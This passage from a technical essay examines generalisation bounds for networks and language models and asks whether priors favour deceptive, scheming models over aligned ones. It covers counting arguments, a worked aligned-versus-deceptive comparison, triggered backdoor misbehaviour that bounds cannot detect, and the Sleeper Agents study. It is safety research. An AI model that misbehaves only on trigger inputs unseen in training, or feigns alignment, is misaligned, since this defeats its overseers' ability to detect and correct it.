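where θ₀ is the random starting point, A is a fixed random matrix and w is a much shorter list of numbers. A random seed is enough to regenerate θ₀ and A, so the description only has to contain w. They trained w, rounded its entries to a few learned values and gave the most common values the shortest codes. Their best network for handwritten digits took 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,100 bits. The table gives their bounds on the error rate.

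| Dataset | Guessing | Prior fixed before any data | Prior built from part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

For the last column, Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on part of the data, centred the prior on the result and computed the bound from the remaining examples. The bound is valid because the prior doesn't depend on those examples. But nearly all the learning can happen while building the prior, in which case the bound amounts to a test on held-out data. They found that this happened in practice, and argue that only the bounds in the middle column help to explain generalisation.

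Pretraining raises the same issue. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet and centring the prior on its weights lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%. That bound covers what the network learned in fine-tuning, but doesn't explain why pretraining succeeded.

All these guarantees apply to the compressed networks. An uncompressed network's error is at most the error of a compressed surrogate plus the rate at which the two disagree, so a bound on the surrogate's error can also give a useful bound on the original's if the two rarely disagree. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) derives bounds through surrogate models.

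### Bounds for language models

The calculation is harder for language models because the tokens in a document are not independent and the log loss has no upper limit, since a model can give almost no probability to the token that comes next. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi et al., 2023) counts each document as one example and mixes the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of V tokens, every token then gets a probability of at least α/V, so the loss can't exceed log₂(V/α) bits.

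They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, using a compressed parameterisation similar to the one for images.

| Model | Loss on held-out text | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed GPT-2 | 10.53 bits per token | 12.12 |
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 4.35 | 70.76 |
| Guessing | 15.62 | – |

The bound for the ordinary model is vacuous, and the compressed model often writes ungrammatical text. The same method gave a bound of 12.01 bits for a model with 849 million weights, slightly better than the bound for the small model.

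*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) made the sample far larger by counting tokens instead of documents. Its bounds can therefore cover models with ordinary training, including LLaMA2-70B, after each weight is rounded to between 2 and 4 bits. At 2 bits, 70 billion weights take 140 billion bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens of text, the square root in the bound is about 0.20. If smoothing keeps the loss within a range of 20 bits, the penalty is about 4 bits per token, which is small enough for a nonvacuous bound.

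But the token-level bound covers less than the document-level one. It averages over the contexts in the training text, with only the next token redrawn, so it gives no guarantee for other contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the bounded quantity is still informative, because the next token is often hard to predict even in a familiar context. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, their approximation of that quantity had a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on other tasks.

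Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound by taking into account how much the loss varies. For a model with N weights at b bits each and D training tokens, let C be roughly (N/D) · b · ln 2. Their bound is then

new loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + loss from rounding,

where Σ measures the variation in the loss. The largest term is now proportional to C instead of its square root, which helps when C is small. In their illustration, each weight takes 3 bits, there are 20 training tokens per weight and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The four added terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, or 1.8 in total. These figures are in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. With a training loss of 2, the bound is 3.8 nats, or about 5.5 bits, against 15.6 bits for guessing.

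Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia language models, rounded to 4 bits per weight, but left out the largest because rounding it failed. The bound improved as the models grew. It applies to a rounded and smoothed version of each model, although that version is much closer to the original than the compressed GPT-2 was to its original.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by counting active features instead of weights. The features come from a dictionary of about 25,000 for GPT-2 and 16,000 for Gemma-2B. With 200,000 samples, the bound for GPT-2 was 14.84 bits, just below the 15.62 for guessing. With 32,000 samples, it was 20.11 bits, which is vacuous. The bounds for Gemma-2B, a larger model, were nonvacuous with both sample sizes.

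### The case for an Occam prior

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of these papers by Lotfi and Finzi, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the bounds explain why huge networks generalise. Older bounds grew with the range of functions a network could represent, so they were vacuous for any network able to fit random labels. A PAC-Bayes bound depends instead on the prior probability of the solutions that training finds, so a network able to fit noise can still have a good guarantee if it finds a compressible solution to a real problem. Wilson recommends combining a very flexible set of models with a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity.

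Experiments with altered data support this account. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, every bound rose to 100%, because no short description fitted the data. Shuffling the pixels removed the advantage that convolutional networks get from processing neighbouring pixels together, and the networks became less compressible and their bounds got worse. Bounds for networks trained on the whole dataset at each step were about as good as those for networks trained with SGD, so the randomness of SGD does not seem essential.

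Wilson also cites Micah Goldblum and colleagues (2024), who found that neural networks, especially large transformers, are biased towards outputs with low Kolmogorov complexity. Even with random weights, language models gave simple number sequences higher probability, and this bias was stronger in larger models. They argue that real datasets have a similar bias. They also showed that a network designed for images can have nonvacuous bounds on tabular data, which suggests that one simplicity bias can suit very different problems.

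Wilson considers the dependence of Kolmogorov complexity on a programming language a minor problem, because a translator between two languages would usually take at most a few kilobytes, while training sets can take terabytes. That is a reasonable reply for a large language model, but even one extra kilobyte would more than triple the description length of the MNIST network.

### Why any prior gives a valid bound

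The derivation doesn't require P to match the bias of the training process. Wilson stresses that any prior will do if we fix it before seeing the data, and that a badly matched one only makes the bound looser. This makes the bounds easy to apply. But a 10,000-bit network with 5% training error has the same 31% bound whether somebody found it by SGD, by guessing or by deliberately searching for a bad solution. A tight bound therefore shows that the solution is compressible, but not that training found it because it is compressible.

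Lotfi and colleagues made their image networks and GPT-2 models compressible by training them only within a small subspace, whose size they chose to improve the bound. Their results show that compressible solutions can fit the data to some extent. Ordinary training, which can change every weight freely, might find a different kind of solution.

The bound by Finzi and colleagues does not have this problem, but it hardly uses Occam's razor. Its main version counts b bits for each weight, so all models of the same size have equally long descriptions, however simple or complex the functions they compute. The bound is nonvacuous because there are 20 training tokens for every weight. A second version uses the model's loss curve to estimate how much information the model has absorbed, and predicts that this information grows more slowly than the model's size. Finzi and colleagues found that this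 version gives worse bounds than the main one at the sizes they tested, and they acknowledge that it does not explain why the complexity is low.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the freedom to choose a prior with functions on the numbers from 0 to 18. There are 361 straight lines of the form a₁x + a₀ and as many cubics of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, so a uniform prior over either set gives the same penalty, ln(1/P(h)) = ln 361 ≈ 5.9. If the true function is a line, a learner with the prior over cubics usually has a high training error, and vice versa. The bound is valid for both learners, but it gives no reason to choose lines before seeing the data.

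### The August 2026 objection

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that appeals to simplicity in deep learning confuse the simplicity of a class of models with the simplicity of the individual models in it. In classical learning theory, a class is simple if it can fit few patterns of labels, and theorems show that such a class has a small gap between training error and error on new data. The individual models can still be complex. For example, we could write down 1,000 random tables of labels in advance and choose the one that fits best. Each table would be very complex by most measures, but the penalty for the size of the class would be tiny, because ln 1,000 is only 6.9.

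Newer explanations rely instead on the simplicity of the individual model that training selects. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to generalisation without a further assumption. They consider PAC-Bayes compression bounds a possible exception because these bounds apply to individual models. But the bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, so the explanation still depends on an assumption about the problem. Lotfi and colleagues supply that assumption by pointing to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets.

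This is right about what the theorem proves, but the results still test that assumption. Networks that fit real image labels had short descriptions under a prior chosen in advance, while networks that fit shuffled labels did not. This is evidence that real images suit this prior, but much weaker evidence about which solutions ordinary training tends to find. The direct measurements by Mingard and colleagues are more relevant to that question.

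Compression bounds are also weak when labels are noisy. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if a fraction q of labels is unpredictable, a network that fits every training label has an error of at least q on new ones, so no bound on the gap can be smaller than q. Compression bounds are much larger than that. Suppose 20% of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong at random. A network that fits them all must store which labels are wrong and what they are, which takes about 1.36 bits per training example. The first bound is then at least √(1.36 × 0.69 / 2), or about 69%, and more data cannot reduce it because the description grows in proportion to the data. This is below the 90% error of random guessing but far above the network's real error, which might be 25%.

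### Which part of the bound does the work

Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis examined Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 bounds in *Position*, a 2025 paper on the fragility of generalisation measures. They found that the compressed networks had a large training error, which rose with the amount of data until it was close to the error on new images, while the complexity term KL(Q‖P) stayed almost flat for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound is tight mainly because of this large training error, so it may reveal more about the compression method than about why the original network generalises.

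One PAC-Bayes measure based on the trained weights gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' real errors differed greatly. Another measure, based on the size of the weights, could rise with more data instead of falling after a small change in the optimiser's settings. Zhang and Louis also cite a 2023 result by Gastpar and colleagues that bounds cannot be uniformly tight for networks with far more parameters than data points.

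A bound based on functions instead of weights did better. It uses P(S), the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set S. If Q is the zero-error posterior, then

KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(S)).

Zhang and Louis estimated P(S) for random weights using a Gaussian process. The resulting bound was close to the real errors, ranked the three datasets correctly and fell with more data, as the errors did. This supports the idea that the prior over functions at random weights explains much of the generalisation on these datasets. But the Gaussian process leaves out feature learning, and the bound can't distinguish between optimisers.

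### New data from the same source

Even a very successful prior also need not help against deception, because P(S) in the function-based bound includes every solution that fits, aligned or deceptive. If P(S) is 2^−10,000 and there are 50,000 training examples, the bound on the average error is about 26%, whether deceptive models make up 1% or 99% of that probability.

Bounds on individual models have the same limitation, because R(h) is the error on new examples from the source of the training data. Suppose a model misbehaves only on inputs that contain a particular trigger, and one in a million inputs from that source does. The misbehaviour then adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to R(h), far less than the uncertainty in any of these bounds. If the source never produces the trigger, R(h) doesn't change. A deceptive model would have a slightly better bound than an aligned one if it had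 the same training error and a shorter description.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to training that rewards a model for answers a program can check. This is closer to the training in which researchers expect deception to arise, but such a guarantee would still cover only new problems from the same distribution as the training problems.

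We can extend a bound to a different source of inputs if we know how much it differs from the training source. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in deployment as in the training source, the error in deployment is at most k · R(h). With k = 10, a guarantee of 1% error in training conditions becomes 10% in deployment. But no finite k works if deployment includes inputs that the training source never produces. A deceptive model could misbehave only on such inputs and still satisfy even the tightest bound.

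## Why changing the prior reverses the verdict on deception

A prior can rank a deceptive model against an aligned one, which a guarantee about new data from the same source as the training data can't do. But different priors give opposite rankings, and people who disagree about deception are often counting different things. The clearest case is the counting argument, which tries to avoid any detailed account of inductive bias.

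### The counting argument and its parody

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* gives two versions of the counting argument. In the strict version, a much wider range of goals is compatible with deception than with alignment, so other things equal we should expect SGD to find a deceptive model. In the hazy version, there only seem to be many ways for a model to end up deceptive, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Carlsmith prefers the hazy version but admits that it is "not especially principled".

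*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* answers with a parody of the counting argument. A network that generalises has to compute a specific function on unseen inputs, while a network that overfits can do almost anything there. More overfitting networks than generalising ones therefore fit the training data, and by this reasoning we should expect SGD to find one that overfits.

Belrose and Pope's example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained in 2022 to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which gives 19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828, functions from pairs to sums. About 10^430,096,561 of these fit the 992 training problems. If those were all equally likely, the network would get each unseen sum right with probability 1/19,999, and its chance of getting at least half of them right would be about one in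 10^185,000,000. Yet such networks do generalise to new sums. The parody also implies that wider networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, but they usually generalise better.

Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent the bad functions, because Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that do, using the poisoning method described earlier. On a task with two classes, the poisoned networks classified nearly all the training data correctly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50% and networks trained with ordinary SGD scored 98.5%. The poisoned networks were usually close in weight space to the ones that SGD finds, so SGD avoids bad solutions even when they are nearby.

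Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. The rule works for coins and dice because people make them to land on each side equally often. Even with a die, it fails if we apply it to every orientation in space, since dice almost never come to rest on a corner. Belrose and Pope reject the principle and put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

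Carlsmith replied with an analogy in which Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should give a high probability to Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that Bob spent an afternoon playing golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have misled us about the afternoon, but we still have no better guess about the restaurant than Chinese food. Similarly, the fact that SGD doesn't overfit proves that it is biased towards some solutions, but we would need to know which ones before concluding that the bias favours aligned goals. If SGD is biased towards simple solutions, for example, the simplicity argument applies again.

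The parody does refute a uniform prior over functions. But the failure of one argument for deception doesn't justify an estimate as low as 0.1%, which requires positive evidence that training disfavours deception.

### Functions, algorithms or weights

Hubinger agreed that the overfitting argument fails, but said this is because it counts functions instead of algorithms. Suppose the training data are points on a straight line. Many programs implement the line, since we can take the shortest one and add comments or other bits that do nothing, and every version counts. A count of functions includes the line only once, alongside a vast number of functions that memorise the points and can do anything elsewhere.

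Another commenter suggested treating a network as a one-megabyte program. If a table of the training data fills half of it, the other four million bits can be anything, so about 2^4,000,000 programs memorise the data. This count includes every behaviour on new inputs that can be specified in the free space. If a general rule takes one kilobyte, it leaves nearly eight million bits free, so about 2^7,992,000 programs implement it. The rule is a single function, but it has 2^3,992,000 times as many programs as all the memorising functions combined.

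Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument by reasoning that an overfitting network should be simpler than one that generalises, because it could compute something very simple outside the training set, such as a constant. The calculation above suggests that this parody fails because the network would still have to store the training data, however simple its function is elsewhere. Carlsmith similarly notes that fitting the training data and then switching to a very different function doesn't seem simple.

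Counting programs therefore predicts that networks generalise, so the parody doesn't affect this kind of counting argument. Byrnes added that counting programs amounts to the same thing as preferring short ones. For example, the list of goals that starts with "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness". A program that stops after "the goal is" is also shorter than one that goes on to specify helpfulness, and its goal becomes whatever random bits come next in memory.

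Carlsmith's example of 2^50 concepts, each with a 50-bit label, shows that counting deceptive goals and measuring description length give the same odds. Suppose nearly all of the concepts would work as deceptive goals. Each goal has a weight of 2^−50, so the deceptive goals together have a weight of about 2^50 · 2^−50 = 1, against 2^−50 for the aligned goal. If a deceptive model's description can instead leave the goal unspecified, using no bits for it, the odds are again 2^50 to one. Citing both the number of deceptive goals and the shortness of a deceptive model's description as separate evidence counts the same 50 bits twice.

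One reader asked what counting possibilities adds if some are much more probable than others. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is near 0.6. The reader also pointed out that moving the game's coin in only a couple of percent of training episodes corrected the game-playing agent that had learned to run right, although countless strange rules also fit those episodes.

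Byrnes answers that such evidence rules out ordinary mistakes but not deceptive goals, since almost any long-term goal gives a capable enough model a reason to answer correctly. He grants that the game-playing agent was far from capable of such reasoning, and that counting arguments give negligible evidence of danger if a model is unable to scheme for other reasons.

Belrose objected to counting programs, as well as to counting functions, because training only adjusts the weights of a fixed circuit. The relevant measure is the distribution from which developers draw the starting weights. Belrose would not call an argument based on this distribution a counting argument, since it doesn't assume that outcomes are equally likely. The claim that more of the distribution leads to deceptive models than to aligned ones is then empirical and could easily be false.

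Both sides would accept a count of weights, but neither has one. Hubinger said he would be happy to count weights, but thinks nobody understands weight space well enough to do it, so he uses the most realistic prior he can reason about, usually a speed or circuit prior. When Belrose proposed using the Gaussian process for very wide networks, Hubinger welcomed the idea but warned that it is hard to connect such low-level properties to deception.

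Whether to count weights or functions could also depend on the optimiser. Scherlis and Belrose compare Adam, a popular variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, to a method that in effect takes steps in function space. Simple functions normally have an advantage because they occupy more of weight space, and an optimiser like this would reduce that advantage. They suggest this may be why networks trained with such optimisers often generalise worse. If so, the right measure for a real training run may lie somewhere between counting weights and counting functions.

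### What to treat as equally likely

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, compares these disputes to Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer depends on how we choose the chord:

- If we pick its two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3.
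- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2.
- If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly over a different quantity, so the question has no answer until we know which method produced the chord. The post argues that counting goals has the same problem. Counting goals reduces a complicated mind to a point in a simpler space, and the share of that space that looks dangerous depends on how we do the reduction, much as Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on some maps.

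A commenter replied that goals compatible with human survival make up a tiny share of almost any such space, unless somebody builds in very specific information. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The author supposes that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Yet evolution produces legs easily, because selection can make a rare property common. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but says this evidence is weaker the further the count is from how training really works.

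Human text and human feedback supply a great deal of specific information. But that information need not favour an aligned model over a deceptive one that has learned it too and gives the same answers.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right thing to count. The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to variables that explain the others. Goals would qualify if a model had a separate slot for its goal and the slot's contents explained the model's behaviour. Belrose and Pope think a goal is usually just a convenient description of behaviour. They also think a separate slot would be wasteful, because the model would have to store knowledge useful only for goals it doesn't have.

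They add that even an explicit internal objective need not be the goal of the whole system. Their example is a hospital planner that generates many plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, it would find ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having staff clean the operating room forever, rather than plot against the hospital's lawyers.

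Carlsmith answers that some goals do explain behaviour. People buy tickets to New York because they want to go there, and they can represent that goal and reason about how to achieve it. If future models plan in this way, they have goals in the sense the argument requires. Otherwise, there may be no goal whose length a prior could penalise.

### One pair of models under every prior

The example below grants that models have goals of this kind. Its numbers are invented for illustration and don't estimate anything about real networks.

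Two models behave identically in training and have the same world model and planner. The aligned model stores its objective in 300 bits. The deceptive model needs 150 bits, 10 for its goal and 140 for extra machinery. The task takes a million operations per input, and the deceptive model uses another 50,000 to work out what its trainers want and whether to go along with it.

| Prior | Which model it favours | What would reverse the result |
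|---|---|---|
| Program length (Solomonoff) | Deceptive, by 150 bits | Extra machinery of more than 290 bits |
| Length plus the logarithm of time (S_Kt) | Deceptive, by 149.93 bits | A deceptive model more than 2^150 times as slow |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior (S_Fast) | Deceptive, by 299.93 bits | A deceptive model more than 2^300 times as slow |
| Length plus one bit per operation | Aligned, by 49,850 bits | A charge below 0.003 bits per operation |
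| One bit per gate | Aligned, by 49,850 bits | Fewer than 150 extra gates for deception |

A logarithmic penalty for 5% more time is log₂ 1.05, or about 0.07 bits, so it hardly affects the result. S_Fast is a speed prior, but it favours the deceptive model twice as strongly as the Solomonoff prior does because it doubles the penalty on length. The last row assumes that each extra operation and each stored bit takes one gate.

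As before, too high a penalty per operation would favour memorisation. If the general rule takes a million operations, the prior starts to favour the earlier table of a million labels at about 3.3 bits per operation. Penalties between 0.003 and 3.3 bits per operation therefore favour the aligned model without favouring the table.

The theorems about weight norm are too imprecise to rank this pair. In Musat's looped networks, for example, if the whole program takes about a million bits, 150 bits correspond to only seven or eight of the smallest weights.

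None of the numbers in the example affect a kernel prior, because it depends only on how outputs vary across inputs. In the earlier Gaussian-process example, the prior probability of a switch to bad behaviour was equivalent to a penalty of about 77 bits if the new input had a kernel value of 0.98 with a training input, but only about 3 bits if the kernel value was 0.1. To reach a verdict, we would have to know how different the inputs that trigger the deceptive model's bad behaviour are from the training inputs, as measured by the network's kernel.

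Using a function's probability under random weights as the prior also requires an assumption about which functions random weights favour. If they favour functions with short programs, the result may resemble the table's first row. If they favour functions whose lists of outputs compress well, the lengths of the two goals may not matter.

Under basin volume, the verdict depends on whether the extra operations need weights of their own. If the deceptive model can reuse existing weights and each stored bit halves the volume, its region is 2^150 times as large as the aligned model's. If each extra operation instead needs its own weight, as it might in a network without loops, the deceptive model has 50,000 more weights to specify. The aligned model then has the larger region if each of those weights takes more than 0.003 bits to specify, which means excluding just 0.2% of its range. At 4 bits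 per weight, the aligned model's region is 2^199,850 times as large. Current estimates of volume are far too imprecise to detect a difference of 150 bits.

Under the two-part code, the aligned model would make up the 150-bit difference over a trillion training tokens if its loss were lower by 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits per token.

Saving 150 bits barely changes a PAC-Bayes bound. Suppose the whole aligned model takes 10,000 bits and the deceptive one 9,850. With 50,000 training examples and a 5% chance that the bound fails, the complexity penalty is 26.3% for the aligned model and 26.1% for the deceptive one. For a model of 140 billion bits, the same saving would shrink the penalty by about half a billionth of its size.

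### The choices that decide the result

The comparison of program lengths depends most on whether each model is assumed to store the training objective or compute it. In the example, the aligned model stores it in 300 bits, while the deceptive model derives it on each input. Suppose instead that the aligned model has a 50-bit pointer to something in its world model and uses 50,000 operations to work out what the pointer means. It is now 100 bits shorter than the deceptive model and no slower, so every prior in the table favours it. The deceptive model would be shorter again only if its extra machinery took fewer than 40 bits.

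Requiring both models to store the objective also reverses the result. The deceptive model would then need 450 bits and the aligned model 300, and any operations the deceptive model still used for scheming would also count against it. Hubinger's conclusion is therefore strongest when an aligned model has to store an objective that a deceptive model can work out.

How a prior measures time matters as much as how heavily it penalizes it. Suppose the million operations form 1,000 layers of 1,000 operations each. The deceptive model could do its extra work in 50 additional layers, or it could add 50 operations to each existing layer. Under a penalty of one bit per layer, the additional layers add 50 bits and the wider layers add none, so the prior favors the deceptive model by 100 bits in the first case and 150 in the second. Under a penalty of one bit per operation, the prior would disfavor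 it by nearly 50,000 bits in both cases.

Memory that persists between tasks has a similar effect. If the deceptive model saves its conclusion, it averages fewer than 150 extra operations per task after about 333 tasks. A penalty of one bit per operation would then favour deception, unless storing and rereading the conclusion took as many operations as it avoided.

The comparison also depends on the programming language and on which capabilities we assume both models have. Changing the language could reverse a gap of 150 bits, just as it could reverse the smaller gaps discussed earlier. The capabilities are harder to settle. Byrnes assumes that a very capable model already has the planning ability that deception requires. If so, and if that ability covers all 140 bits of extra machinery, the deceptive model's lead grows to 290 bits. But if the task doesn't require long-term planning, the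 aligned model may not have that ability, and then we have to count all of it in the deceptive model's length. If planning took an extra 1,000 bits, the aligned model would lead by 850.

Holding the network's size fixed can remove the penalty on computation time. If the network has enough spare capacity for the 50,000 extra operations, the prior distinguishes the models only by their description length.

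Experiments might show which kind of penalty training applies. Hubinger cites *Sleeper Agents*, a study in which he and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared and then gave them safety training. The deceptive behaviour disappeared from small models but persisted in large ones, including models that wrote out deceptive reasoning during the safety training. We would expect a steep enough speed penalty to remove such reasoning, but Hubinger considers the result strong evidence that training doesn't do so automatically. A critic in the same discussion objected that the researchers had installed the behaviour deliberately. Reasoning that arises because a model is pursuing some other goal might respond differently to training, and the experiment didn't test whether SGD would produce such reasoning by itself.
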